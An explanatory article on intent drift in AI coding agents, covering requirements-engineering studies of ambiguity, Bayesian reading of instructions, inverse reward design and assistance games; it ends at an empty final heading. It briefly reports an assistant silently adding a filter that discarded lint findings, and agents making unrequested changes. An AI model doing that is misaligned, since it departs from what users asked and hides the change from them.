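# Intent drift when AI models turn short instructions into detailed specifications

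## What happens between a short instruction and a detailed specification

Intent drift occurs when a detailed specification departs from what the person who asked for the work wanted. A specification is a text or formal document stating what the finished work must do. Drift can arise whenever an AI model expands an instruction of a sentence or two into a detailed plan or specification that later work follows, a step called elaboration. The instruction is too short to contain most of the detail, so the model draws it from files it reads, patterns in its training data, the person's answers to questions, or guesswork.

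Intent here means what the person wants from the work, including what they did not say but would endorse if asked. The unsaid part is usually larger. For example, few people who request an online shop think to mention that it should not lose customers' orders.

Software engineers knew this problem long before language models existed, and requirements engineering, which studies how people's needs become software specifications, grew up around it. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that AI makes the problem worse because models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right whether or not it is. A human colleague who hears that a database query should be "fast" will probably ask how fast, and under what load. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that a coding agent (a language model that can read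 and edit files and run programs) may pick an answer without asking. One practitioner told them that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

### The payment example

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) introduces its benchmark of incomplete instructions with the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request is sensible, but the shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost. A module that follows the instruction literally will send the payment again and charge the customer twice.

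The stated requirements are those the instruction expresses. In the shop example, they are a retry module that makes the payment again. The inferred requirements are those the model works from after reading the instruction and its context. An agent that opens the logs might add that the module must first check whether the earlier payment succeeded. The true requirements are those the finished work must meet to serve its purpose, whether or not the person knows them. Here, the customer must pay for each order exactly once.

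Liu and colleagues model the true requirements as a set R = {r₁, …, rₙ}, in which each rᵢ is a test on the finished project that scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The outcome is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, so a single failure makes it zero. A retry module that handles timeouts flawlessly but charges twice has therefore failed. The instruction states the user's version of R, which is partial and possibly mistaken. The agent's estimate of R starts from the instruction and can improve as the agent reads files and runs experiments. Literal execution means that the agent's estimate never moves beyond the user's version.

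Intent and true requirements are closely related, and some work merges them. *BeSpec* (2026) contrasts "written intent" with "true intent", by which it means what the task actually requires. But people can be wrong about what their own task needs. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the user proposes splitting text in SQL, the standard language for database queries, at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. A specification that copies this proposal follows the user's request but leads to a program that breaks.

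Whether that counts as intent drift depends on how the question is put to the shop owner. If somebody asks whether the module should pay again after a timeout, the owner says yes. If somebody instead shows the owner a logged order whose payment went through and asks whether to charge that customer again, the owner says no. Both answers are sincere, but the second is a better guide to what the owner wants because only it rests on the facts. A person may still hold a mistaken view after seeing the evidence, so a specification can match the person's intent but miss the true requirements, or meet those requirements against the person's wishes.

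### Omission, distortion and addition

Suppose the agent in the shop writes a specification before changing any code. The specification can omit part of the owner's intent, for example by setting the number of retries, the delay between them and the wording of the error message without requiring that the customer pay only once. It can distort a requirement, for example by having the shop collect payment for timed-out orders when the owner meant unpaid orders, which are a different set. It can also add something the owner neither requested nor would endorse, such as storing customers' card details so that retries can run overnight.

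The words "nor would endorse" exclude additions that the owner would welcome. For example, the instruction also doesn't tell the module to look up the earlier payment first, but the owner would be glad to see that line in the specification, so it is part of the intent and not drift. Counting the lines that the owner did not dictate would therefore be a poor measure of drift.

Engineers at Meta faced the same difficulty when they built a tool to score how far an agent's code strays from what the developer wanted. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) sort drift into two types. "Did Not Follow instructions" covers omission and distortion: missing deliverables, ignored constraints and solutions to the wrong problem. "Unrequested Changes" covers addition, but the tool penalises only changes that are risky or clearly out of scope. It doesn't penalise an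 agent for adding a missing check for empty values, for example. Because the tool compares finished code with intent, a bad score can result from an error in elaborating the instruction or from a later coding mistake.

In practice, these forms overlap. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, a designer of developer tools describes asking an assistant for a simple lint rule, an automatic check that flags suspect code. The rule was supposed to detect problems broadly, but the assistant added an elaborate filtering system that silently discarded findings. The addition therefore also distorted the rule's purpose. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that such changes are easy to miss, because the designer noticed this one only by chance, when an unfamiliar constant scrolled past in the code.

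### What leaves room for drift

An instruction is underspecified when it omits requirements that matter, so that several incompatible results fit it. The shop owner's sentence fits both a module that checks the earlier payment and one that does not. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) gives the example "Add photo sharing to my app", which it says leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) lists a few of them: which file formats, what size limit, who may see the pictures, and where the app stores them.

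A statement is ambiguous when its words have more than one reasonable reading. Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." Applied to the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the instruction may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Anyone who sees both readings can settle the matter with one question. Underspecification is harder to deal with because one first has to notice that something is missing. The payment instruction is both ambiguous and underspecified. "Pay again" can mean sending the payment a second time or getting it to succeed this time, and neither reading covers the logs.

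Incomplete first instructions are common, at least in programming. Liu and colleagues had human annotators read 100 conversations drawn at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real exchanges between developers and coding agents. In 56% of the conversations, the first instruction left out requirements that turned out to be necessary. Users later added substantive requirements in those conversations, and the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of them from information already available to it, such as the state of the project or an error message. The sample is small, and annotators who knew what the user went on to say may have found the requirements easier to infer than the agent would have.

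### Drift without a change of mind

Some later requirements come from intent change, which is a change in what the person wants. If the shop owner decides on Tuesday to drop the retry module and offer bank transfers instead, Monday's specification may have been faithful when the agent wrote it.

Papers from 2026 often use "intent drift" for this topic too, but not always for the same part of it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, use the term for a user withdrawing or replacing an earlier commitment. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, use it for a problem that can follow, in which the withdrawn or replaced parts of the request still shape the model's output. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) distinguishes a goal that changes during a conversation from one that the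 user communicated badly at the start, and tests agents on both in a single benchmark called Drift-Bench++.

An intent change can cause intent drift, because a specification that nobody updates after the owner changes course no longer matches what the owner wants. But drift can also happen without such a change, as it did with the retry module, whose owner wanted the same thing throughout. There is also evidence that revisions themselves can make a model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the same tasks in different forms. It scored 0.778 out of 1 when a single message held the whole task, 0.734 in a long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 in equally long conversations in which the user kept revising the request.

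### Where elaboration happens

Models often expand short instructions during ordinary working sessions. Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the model reads the project and writes out the steps it will take before it edits anything. The plan may run to a page or more, and the user may read it closely, skim it or approve it without reading it. Without a written plan, the model still makes the same choices, but the user can see them only in the code.

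In spec-driven development, a model first drafts a specification from a short description, and the specification then guides the coding. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, sums up the practice as "documentation first". With Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, the user describes in general terms what to build and why. The agent then writes, in turn, a full specification covering who will use the product and what success looks like, a technical plan based on constraints the user supplies, a list of small tasks, and the code. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, generates three files, for requirements, design and tasks. According to Kiro's *Feature Specs*, each requirement takes the form WHEN [a condition or event occurs] THE SYSTEM SHALL [behave in a stated way]. In both tools, the model does most of the writing, and the person usually checks each document before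 the next one begins. Kiro also has a faster option, Quick Spec, which asks clarifying questions at the start and then produces all three files with no approval in between. The practice is new but already widespread. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them dating from 2025 or later.

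### How an early error spreads

Engineers distinguish validation, which checks whether a specification describes what the person wants, from verification, which checks whether the work meets the specification. The software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as "am I building the right product?" and "am I building the product right?" respectively. Textbooks still repeat his wording, among them GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Writing on spec-driven development sometimes blurs the terms. For example, the phase that Piskala labels "validate" mainly checks whether the code meets the specification, which is verification in Boehm's terms.

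The payment example shows what happens when verification is the only check. Suppose the model's requirements file contains this line: WHEN a payment request times out THE SYSTEM SHALL submit the payment again. The line is clear, easy to test, and consistent with the rest of the file. The design file accordingly describes a queue of payments to retry. The task list breaks the queue into pieces and includes a test that simulates a timeout and checks for a second submission. The agent writes the code and the test passes. The shop now charges customers twice, although each document agrees with the one before it.

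Worse, the checks would make the error harder to correct. If an agent working on the last task read the logs and wrote code that blocked the second payment, the test would fail, and the obvious fix would be to restore the double charge. Piskala allows for revising a specification that turns out to be wrong, but a mismatch between specification and code prompts the revision, and here the two match.

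*DevIntent* (2026) checked solutions to 49 algorithm problems for violations of constraints that a developer would take for granted and leave unsaid. Even when solutions passed the stated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated such constraints in about 54.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 63.5%. Both are older models, and the problems were small. Planning first does not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues had agents using more recent models write a plan and then carry it out. The agents often stopped exploring too soon while planning, then faithfully built the part of the task that the plan covered.

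The remaining step is validation, which depends on the user. GitHub tells Spec Kit users that their role is to verify as well as steer, and that they should ask at each phase whether the specification captures what they want to build. Lahiri holds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, which is right as a statement about intent. But the shop's true requirements are recorded in its payment logs, and an owner who hasn't read them and believes that a timeout means a failed payment will approve the line about resubmitting the payment.

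## Ambiguity and unnoticed misreading in human projects

People misread one another's instructions too. In many software projects, an analyst interviews a customer and then writes down what the software must do. If the analyst notices that a remark is unclear, asking the customer usually resolves it. It is more troublesome when the analyst adopts a wrong reading without noticing that others exist. Researchers call this "subconscious" or "unconscious" disambiguation. The specification then departs from the customer's intent, although both people believe they agree.

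### How an analyst misreads a customer

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, describe listening as a process with two steps. The analyst first interprets a remark, which means giving the words some meaning. The analyst then accepts that meaning if it fits what they already believe about the project. Those beliefs concern the goals of the system (G), the requirements stated so far (R), the customer's field of work (D) and the rough design that the analyst has in mind (S). If k is what the customer means, the analyst has access to it only under these conditions, where ∧ stands for "and":

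accessible(k) = interpretable(k) ∧ acceptable(k)

acceptable(k) = fits G ∧ fits R ∧ fits D ∧ fits S

The second step is the weak point because the analyst checks the reading against their own beliefs, not the customer's. A wrong reading will pass if the analyst has a matching mistaken belief about the project. For example, an analyst who believes that a timeout means a failed payment will take the shop owner's "pay again" as a request to resend the payment. That reading won't seem odd to them, though someone who had read the logs would have stopped to ask what the owner meant.

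Ferrari and colleagues use "ambiguity" more broadly than most writers. They call a remark ambiguous when the analyst takes from it a meaning the customer didn't intend, or no meaning at all. They distinguish four outcomes.

The first is unclarity, in which the analyst finds no acceptable meaning. One customer wanted a phone app that repaints the walls of a room on screen "taking light into account". The analyst didn't understand the phrase until the customer explained that the new colour should keep the shading of the real wall. In other cases the words are clear but their meaning doesn't fit what the analyst knows. A customer who wanted a recycling app mentioned fines for sorting rubbish wrongly. The analyst knew of no such fines, but they existed where the customer lived.

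Multiple understanding occurs when the analyst sees two or more acceptable meanings. A customer planning a website for sending legislative proposals to parliament wanted it to show what was happening "in specific areas". That could mean regions or policy topics, so the analyst asked, and the customer meant regions.

Incorrect disambiguation occurs when the analyst sees only one meaning and it is the wrong one. Sometimes the analyst notices a problem. One customer described a fitness game in which the player could choose what type of character to "create". The analyst took this to mean picking a character at the start, couldn't see the point of that, and asked. The character was supposed to develop according to the player's training. At other times, the wrong meaning seems plausible and the conversation moves on. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change",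 and the analyst assumed she meant the speed of the rocking. She meant the direction, which became clear only later, when she described sequences of "three in this direction, two in this direction".

Correct disambiguation is the everyday case in which a phrase has more than one meaning but only the right one fits the context. When people hear that a friend went to the bank to open an account, they don't think of a river bank. Ferrari and colleagues include this outcome on theoretical grounds. They never observed it, because nothing in the conversation shows when it happens.

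The table sets out the logic, with k′ standing for any meaning that the customer did not intend.

| Outcome | Intended meaning (k) | Other meaning (k′) | What the analyst does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclarity | Makes no sense or doesn't fit | Doesn't come up | Asks |
| Multiple understanding | Fits | Fits | Asks |
| Incorrect disambiguation, noticed | Missed | Comes up but doesn't fit | Asks |
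| Incorrect disambiguation, unnoticed | Missed | Fits | Carries on |
| Correct disambiguation | Fits | Comes up but doesn't fit | Carries on |

The last two rows feel the same to the analyst. Analysts who misread a phrase without noticing are not unsure, so asking them to speak up when they are unsure will not catch the misreading. The customer may be equally unaware. Berry (2007), in *Requirements Engineering*, calls writing a phrase without realising that it has a second reading "subconscious ambiguation".

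### The interviews behind the model

Ferrari and colleagues developed these categories from 34 staged interviews. Eighteen people played the customer and brought their own ideas for software. Eleven of them were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview and noted remarks that seemed ambiguous, which gave the team 232 fragments of speech to sort.

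Ferrari and colleagues call the result a vision paper, not a rigorous empirical study. They sorted the fragments themselves while still devising the categories, and another analyst might have had trouble with different remarks. The method also undercounts unnoticed misreadings because it includes only those that came to light later in the same conversation. These made up 7% of the ambiguous fragments in the interviews with experts and 1% in those with software engineers. Ferrari and colleagues suspect that the expert interviews produced more because they were longer and because the analyst had by then learned to look for such cases.

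The interviews suggest that ambiguity is useful when somebody notices it. Discussing an ambiguous remark nearly always brought out something the customer hadn't said. One customer wanted an app to show when the next bus would come and where it was. The analyst couldn't see why anyone would need the bus's location. The customer explained that people could travel some other way if the bus was stuck in traffic, a goal nobody had mentioned before.

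### A failed project with an ambiguous specification

Engineers often blame ambiguous requirements for failed projects. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, tested this belief on a project that seemed to confirm it. A contractor put about 21 person-years into a data-processing system, roughly four times the original estimate. The project was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that the ambiguous specification had caused many of them.

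The specification was ambiguous. Three professionals from outside the project each wrote down how they understood 102 of its 279 requirements, then met to compare their readings. They agreed on 36, had two readings of another 41 and had three readings of the remaining 25, so 66 were ambiguous. Two reviewers using a checklist of ambiguity types flagged 82, most often for vague wording. A program that analyses grammar found more than one possible structure in 94 of the 95 requirements it could process, but many such ambiguities are harmless because a human reader would think of only one meaning.

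De Bruijn and Dekkers then looked for the causes of 40 serious issues. They picked five because ambiguity seemed a likely cause, and drew the other 35 at random. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of a requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. They also excluded cases where the testers and the contractor understood the requirement the same way but the testers preferred a different design.

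Only one of the 40 issues came from an ambiguous requirement. The requirement was that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and nobody had defined "reasonable". Speeding up the programs took about 550 hours, around 2% of the budget overrun. The contractor accepted that 27 of the other issues were implementation faults. Five concerned behaviour that no requirement covered, three arose because testers had overlooked an existing feature, three could not be reproduced, and one was a request for a new feature.

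The explanation De Bruijn and Dekkers give is that everybody knew the text was unclear. The contractor distrusted it from the start, drew up an elaborate design and held workshops with the customer, which were budgeted at 180 hours. The ambiguity therefore took up time, but it didn't mislead people who were already looking out for it. They speculate that ambiguity might do more damage in a document that seems high-quality, because developers would be less inclined to question it.

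What the specification left out seems to have mattered more than what it left unclear. The authors rechecked 13 of the 27 issues that the contractor had accepted as faulty implementation and found no requirement behind nine of them. The contractor had simply thought the complaints reasonable. With the five missing requirements and the one request for something new, at least 15 of the 40 issues were about behaviour that the specification didn't ask for, compared with one about something it left unclear. The difference is large, though some of the 15 may only reflect the testers' taste in design, so they may not all be omissions from the customer's intent.

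However, an issue could count as ambiguity only if the testers and the developers read the same line differently. If both misread it in the same way, no tester would have reported it, and it would have gone uncounted.

In *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) studied a successful project with 205 requirements and continual testing. They traced three of the 100 defects they examined to ambiguity, according to Ribeiro's (2016) summary in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*. This fits the Dutch result, although continual testing may also catch misreadings before they become expensive.

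### Ambiguities that nobody notices

Ribeiro thought the random samples used in both studies could easily miss a rare ambiguity that does serious damage. Ribeiro therefore searched three specifications from one company for "persistent ambiguity", meaning the kinds that people seldom recognise and so never discuss. One kind is a badly placed "only". "The system shall only email invoices to customers" might mean that the system emails nothing but invoices, or that nobody but customers receives them.

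Such ambiguities had survived several rounds of inspection in all three projects. They occurred once every 15 pages on average, ranging from once in about three pages to once in 56. Ribeiro asked the chief requirements engineer of each project about the ones that could do the most damage. None had caused expensive damage, because the engineers on each project all seemed to have settled on the same reading without thinking about it. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, present these cases as a determined attempt to refute the two earlier studies, but the attempt failed.

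Ribeiro attributes the result to the engineers' shared understanding of the company's norms and business processes, so it may not hold for teams without that understanding. The result is also limited because the company was known for taking requirements seriously and the chief engineers had time to review only a few ambiguities each. Ribeiro suggests that interpretations may diverge more when a project brings together people from different countries, industries or native languages, or when a company outsources the work.

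Agreement within a team helps only if the shared reading is right. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, repeat an example from the literature on nuclear safety. The requirement was to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varied continually, so the phrase could refer to the mean over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum and didn't notice the alternatives. That reading is dangerous when the tank has large, rapid waves, because each trough below 100 metres restarts the count and the pumps keep running.

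Translating a requirement into a formal notation does not reliably expose this kind of error. Kamsties and colleagues warn that the translator may unknowingly misinterpret an ambiguous sentence and produce a formal requirement that is unambiguously wrong. The customer's own experts often can't read the notation well enough to object. In experiments with students, building a formal model revealed only 9% of the ambiguities in a document. Teams of three reviewers using purpose-made inspection techniques found 18 to 25%. The students who built formal models still interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, so most of the ambiguities were harmless even though few were noticed.

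### Readers who have nobody to ask

Experiments in which people have only a text to work from are less reassuring than the case studies. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) asked 25 participants from industry and universities to turn four written requirements into domain models, which are diagrams of the things a system deals with and the links between them. One requirement used the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun, one had both defects, and one had neither.

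In the pronoun example, a sentence states that a processing unit stores data for scientific evaluation and that "it" must therefore comply with certain principles of data storage. Grammatically, "it" could be the unit, the data or the evaluation, and each reading leads to a different link in the diagram.

Frattini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the participants' diagrams and used it to generate 6,000 predictions for each kind of requirement. Compared with clean text, an ambiguous pronoun led to more wrong links in 44.6% of the predictions and fewer in 5.2%, and the rest were ties. For the passive voice, which writing guides also warn against, the figures were 11.5% and 10.5%, which is practically no effect on wrong links. The passive voice did make missing links somewhat more likely, presumably because it lets a writer leave out who or what performs an action. The effect of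 ambiguous pronouns seemed weaker among participants who knew the subject well, but there were too few data to confirm this.

Frattini and colleagues report that, in an older experiment, students who translated requirements into more formal specifications misinterpreted between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns.

A wrong link in a diagram is an early error that a colleague or a test may still catch, so neither result shows that ambiguous pronouns ruin projects. But a later reader may also take the link for a fact. Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2015) tested what happens then in *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* They gave 41 students three extracts from a real specification and 45 minutes to write tests based on them. The students were not allowed to ask questions, although some tried.

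About half of the students received a version with two false statements. The obvious one required an error message whenever the imported data were complete and valid. Of these students, 80% noticed it, but only 47% wrote a correct test. The subtle one said that an algorithm would check new records before they became active, whereas in the original a member of staff had to approve them. Nobody noticed it or wrote a correct test for it, including students who had heard the correct procedure in a briefing just before. All the students whose version contained the true statements tested them correctly.

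Mund and colleagues also reworded some true statements as negatives, for instance by replacing "must enter at least one character" with a ban on entering zero characters. This awkward wording caused no significant harm, whereas a clear and plausible falsehood ended up in the tests. The participants were students whose tests were poor in general, and experienced testers might have done better. Once an analyst has written down an unnoticed misreading, it also looks clear and plausible, because the ambiguity that might have prompted a question is gone.

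### Which ambiguities do harm

The case studies and the experiments are compatible. People who work alone from a text do misread it, but projects with plenty of discussion seem to correct most of those errors or avoid them through shared knowledge. Three kinds of ambiguity therefore do little harm: those that people notice and ask about, those with only one sensible reading in context, and those that a whole team reads correctly out of habit. Ambiguity is dangerous when a wrong reading fits what the reader already believes and nothing later contradicts it, as happened with the water tank. Vague phrases such as "reasonable time" look worse but are probably safer, because their vagueness is easy to see.

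Ambiguity still matters despite the low defect counts, because the projects behind those counts had ways of coping with it that took effort, such as the workshops in the Dutch project. The counts also give little information about underspecification, which seems to have caused far more trouble in that project than ambiguity did.

### When a model writes alone

None of these studies involved a language model, so applying their findings to models requires some inference. Several conditions that protected the human teams may be missing when a model expands an instruction without help.

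The most important difference is probably that people knew the text was unclear. The Dutch contractor held workshops because the specification looked bad. A model can turn an equally unclear instruction into tidy numbered requirements that look finished to the user. De Bruijn and Dekkers encountered a small version of this problem when they rewrote five ambiguous requirements. The outside professionals now agreed on the meaning of four of them, and the average length had risen from 25 words to 46. But the test did not check with the customer that the new wording was what they had meant. De Bruijn and Dekkers also found that removing ambiguity could mean imposing a particular solution, which left the developers less freedom than the customer had allowed.

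Human teams also talk a great deal. Mund and colleagues surveyed practitioners at a large multinational company and found that meetings or workshops conveyed requirements in 29 of 31 projects and personal conversations in 27, but written specifications in only 23. The baby-swing misreading became apparent because the mother kept talking. A model that receives two sentences and starts writing has no later remarks to contradict its first reading. Project files can sometimes contradict it instead, as the payment logs would have done in the shop, if the model opens them.

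A model is trained on enough ordinary language to interpret "bank" correctly in a sentence about accounts, and it may handle many harmless ambiguities as well as people do. But it may lack shared background such as the habits of a particular company, which Ribeiro's engineers had absorbed on the job and which may not appear in any file.

In human projects, more than one person usually reads the requirements. In the Dutch project, the test team worked from the original requirements and had little contact with the developers, so its complaints could have exposed a misreading. If one model writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three are likely to contain the same misreading. Running the model again may not help, because models sometimes interpret an underspecified task the same way in every attempt, which is known as semantic collapse.

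Ferrari and colleagues caught some misreadings by summarising what the customer had just said and letting the customer correct the summary. This safeguard could also work with AI models, because a model's specification restates what the user said, and a user who reads it can correct it. But Ferrari's customers heard a short summary while the subject was fresh in their minds, whereas the user of a coding agent may have to read several pages, mostly about details they never mentioned. Even with only three short extracts to read, all the students in the testing experiment who received the subtle falsehood missed it.

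## Reading an instruction as evidence of what is wanted

A model working alone can't ask the customer what an instruction means, as an analyst could, so it has to choose a reading from the instruction and whatever else it can see. Liu and colleagues argue that the model should treat the instruction as evidence of what the work requires and weigh it against other evidence. The theory behind this view is older than language models, and much of it comes from robotics.

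### Bayes' rule for requirements

Let R be one candidate for the full set of requirements, i the instruction, and e the surroundings, meaning the project files, logs and anything else the model can inspect. Bayes' rule gives the probability of R once the model has read both:

P(R | i, e) ∝ P(i | R) P(e | R) P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Scaling the right-hand sides for all candidates so that they add up to 1 gives each candidate's probability. P(R) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before any reading. P(i | R) is the probability that this person would write this instruction if the work required R, and P(e | R) is the probability of finding these surroundings in that case. A language model does not do this calculation when it drafts a specification, but the rule gives a standard for judging the draft.

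In the example of the shop whose checkout keeps timing out, one candidate requires the retry module to check whether the earlier payment went through. The other lets it resend the payment without checking, because timed-out payments in this shop have always failed. The owner would have typed "Add a retry module to pay again" either way, so P(i | R) is the same for both and cancels out. Suppose the first candidate has a prior of 0.3. The model opens the log for one timed-out order and finds a completed payment, which has a probability of 0.8 if the shop needs the check and 0.1 if it doesn't. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability that the shop needs the check is now 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. A second such entry would raise it to about 0.96, but would add little if both came from the same outage.

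The formula assumes that i and e are independent given R, which means that once R is known, the wording of the instruction gives no further information about what is in the files. This assumption is often false. For example, the owner may have written the instruction after seeing an error page that said "payment failed". A model that finds the same message in the code and takes it as confirmation has counted one piece of evidence twice.

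What to write also depends on the consequences of a wrong choice, not just on probability. Suppose omitting a necessary check would lose the shop 50 times what the check costs to build. The check is then worth including if the chance that the shop needs it exceeds 2%, so the model could have justified including it without opening the log. A risky addition, such as storing customers' card details, needs far stronger evidence.

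### What silence means

The same rule applies to what an instruction leaves out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a person needs a feature, that people who need it mention it 90% of the time, and that people who don't need it never do. If the instruction doesn't mention the feature, the chance that the person needs it falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. It is then sensible to leave the feature out.

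People make such inferences all the time. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example from the research on conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice began. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" will usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

But this works only if the person knows that the feature matters. An owner who believes that a timeout means a failed payment won't ask for a check on the earlier payment, whether or not the shop needs one, so silence leaves the probability at 0.5. If m is the chance that someone who needs the feature would mention it, the probability after silence is (1 − m) / (2 − m). If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the owner knowing about the feature, m is 0.45 and the probability after silence is about 0.35.

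UW PLSE's *Being a Long Prompter*, a blog post about instructing coding agents, gives three reasons why a prompt may not mention something: the writer doesn't care about it, couldn't be bothered to write it down, or hadn't realised they cared. Only the first is a reason to leave the matter to the model. Laziness lowers m, and ignorance reduces it to zero. Another reason is that some requirements seem too obvious to mention, such as the online shop not losing its customers' orders. Here m is again close to zero, but the prior is close to 1, so the model should rely on the prior.

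The post recommends telling the model the purpose of the work as well as what to do, because knowing the purpose gives it a better chance of handling requirements the writer hasn't noticed yet. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark around such unnoticed requirements. Each task has five true requirements. The opening instruction never covers more than two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. A model that assumed unstated requirements were unwanted would therefore miss most of what those tasks need.

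### Inverse reward design

Roboticists have met this problem when writing reward functions, the rules that score a robot's behaviour. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest score, so a reward function is a kind of instruction, and designers leave things out of it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes scores for those. The robot later meets lava, for which her function produces an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into it.

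Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence of the one she meant. Its main assumption is that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w\* the weights that express what she wants, and M̃ the environment she was thinking of. Then:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β V)

V is how well, by Alice's true standards, a robot following w̃ would do on average in M̃. The number β stands for her skill as a designer. If β is 0, what she wrote has no connection with what she wants, and the larger β is, the more the robot trusts her. Bayes' rule then runs the inference backwards:

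P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) P(w\*)

This has the same form as P(i | R) P(R) in the rule for requirements, except that it also includes M̃, the situation the writer was imagining. M̃ contains no lava, so every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. Alice would therefore have been equally likely to write her function whether she wanted the robot to avoid lava or had no objection to it. Her function leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged from the prior, but it changes the robot's belief about grass because she was thinking about grass when she wrote it.

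The shop owner was picturing failed payments. The instruction is good evidence of what the owner wants in those cases, but almost none for payments that went through when the response was lost.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. One robot maximised the written function. Another sampled functions that Alice might have meant and chose the route that looked best under the worst of them. The second robot entered the lava less often, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. For the first robot, this was because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. For the second, inference was harder from the classifier's output than from the raw readings.

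The method had to plan for the worst case, because a robot that simply averages over the possible functions behaves exactly as if the average function were the right one, and so ignores its uncertainty. But the paper notes that a robot avoiding everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Likewise, a model that was equally wary of every unstated point would leave out things the user would have welcomed.

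### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the person and the robot both act and can respond to each other, whereas Alice writes her function once and leaves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a two-player game in which both players receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a number θ that only the person knows. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, but it has to learn what that reward is. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, not copy the desire and want coffee itself.

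In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own two items, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act this way will conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It will act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

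A sensible person therefore chooses what to show the robot based on how she expects the robot to interpret it. The robot will misread her if it assumes she is acting only for her own benefit. The same should hold for instructions, because what people write and what they leave out will depend on how they expect the reader to interpret it.

There is some evidence that it does. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to brief a new team member on a project lasting several months. Each had 20 minutes to write a version for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI. The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Participants gave the colleague a direction and left the method open, which the researchers compare to a compass. They gave the AI what the researchers call "railway tracks": templates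 for the output, lists of approved sources, and points at which to stop and report. The participants expected the AI to follow a brief literally and miss its intent.

One participant planning a home renovation listed the city departments that the AI should consult. He would have given a human only the opening paragraphs on the project's purpose, because a competent person would already know where to go. An omission from a brief for a colleague can therefore mean that the writer assumes the colleague knows what to do. If the same writer expects instructions to be followed literally and tries to write down everything that matters, an omission more likely means that they don't care about the detail or never thought of it.

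The study is small, its participants all worked at the researchers' institution, and they never ran the briefs they wrote. The models they had in mind, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, are no longer current, and people may keep writing as if models took instructions literally after models no longer do. The 2016 paper does not solve this coordination problem. Its best solutions assume that the person and the robot can agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is unrealistic because nobody can program the person.

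### When the inference goes wrong

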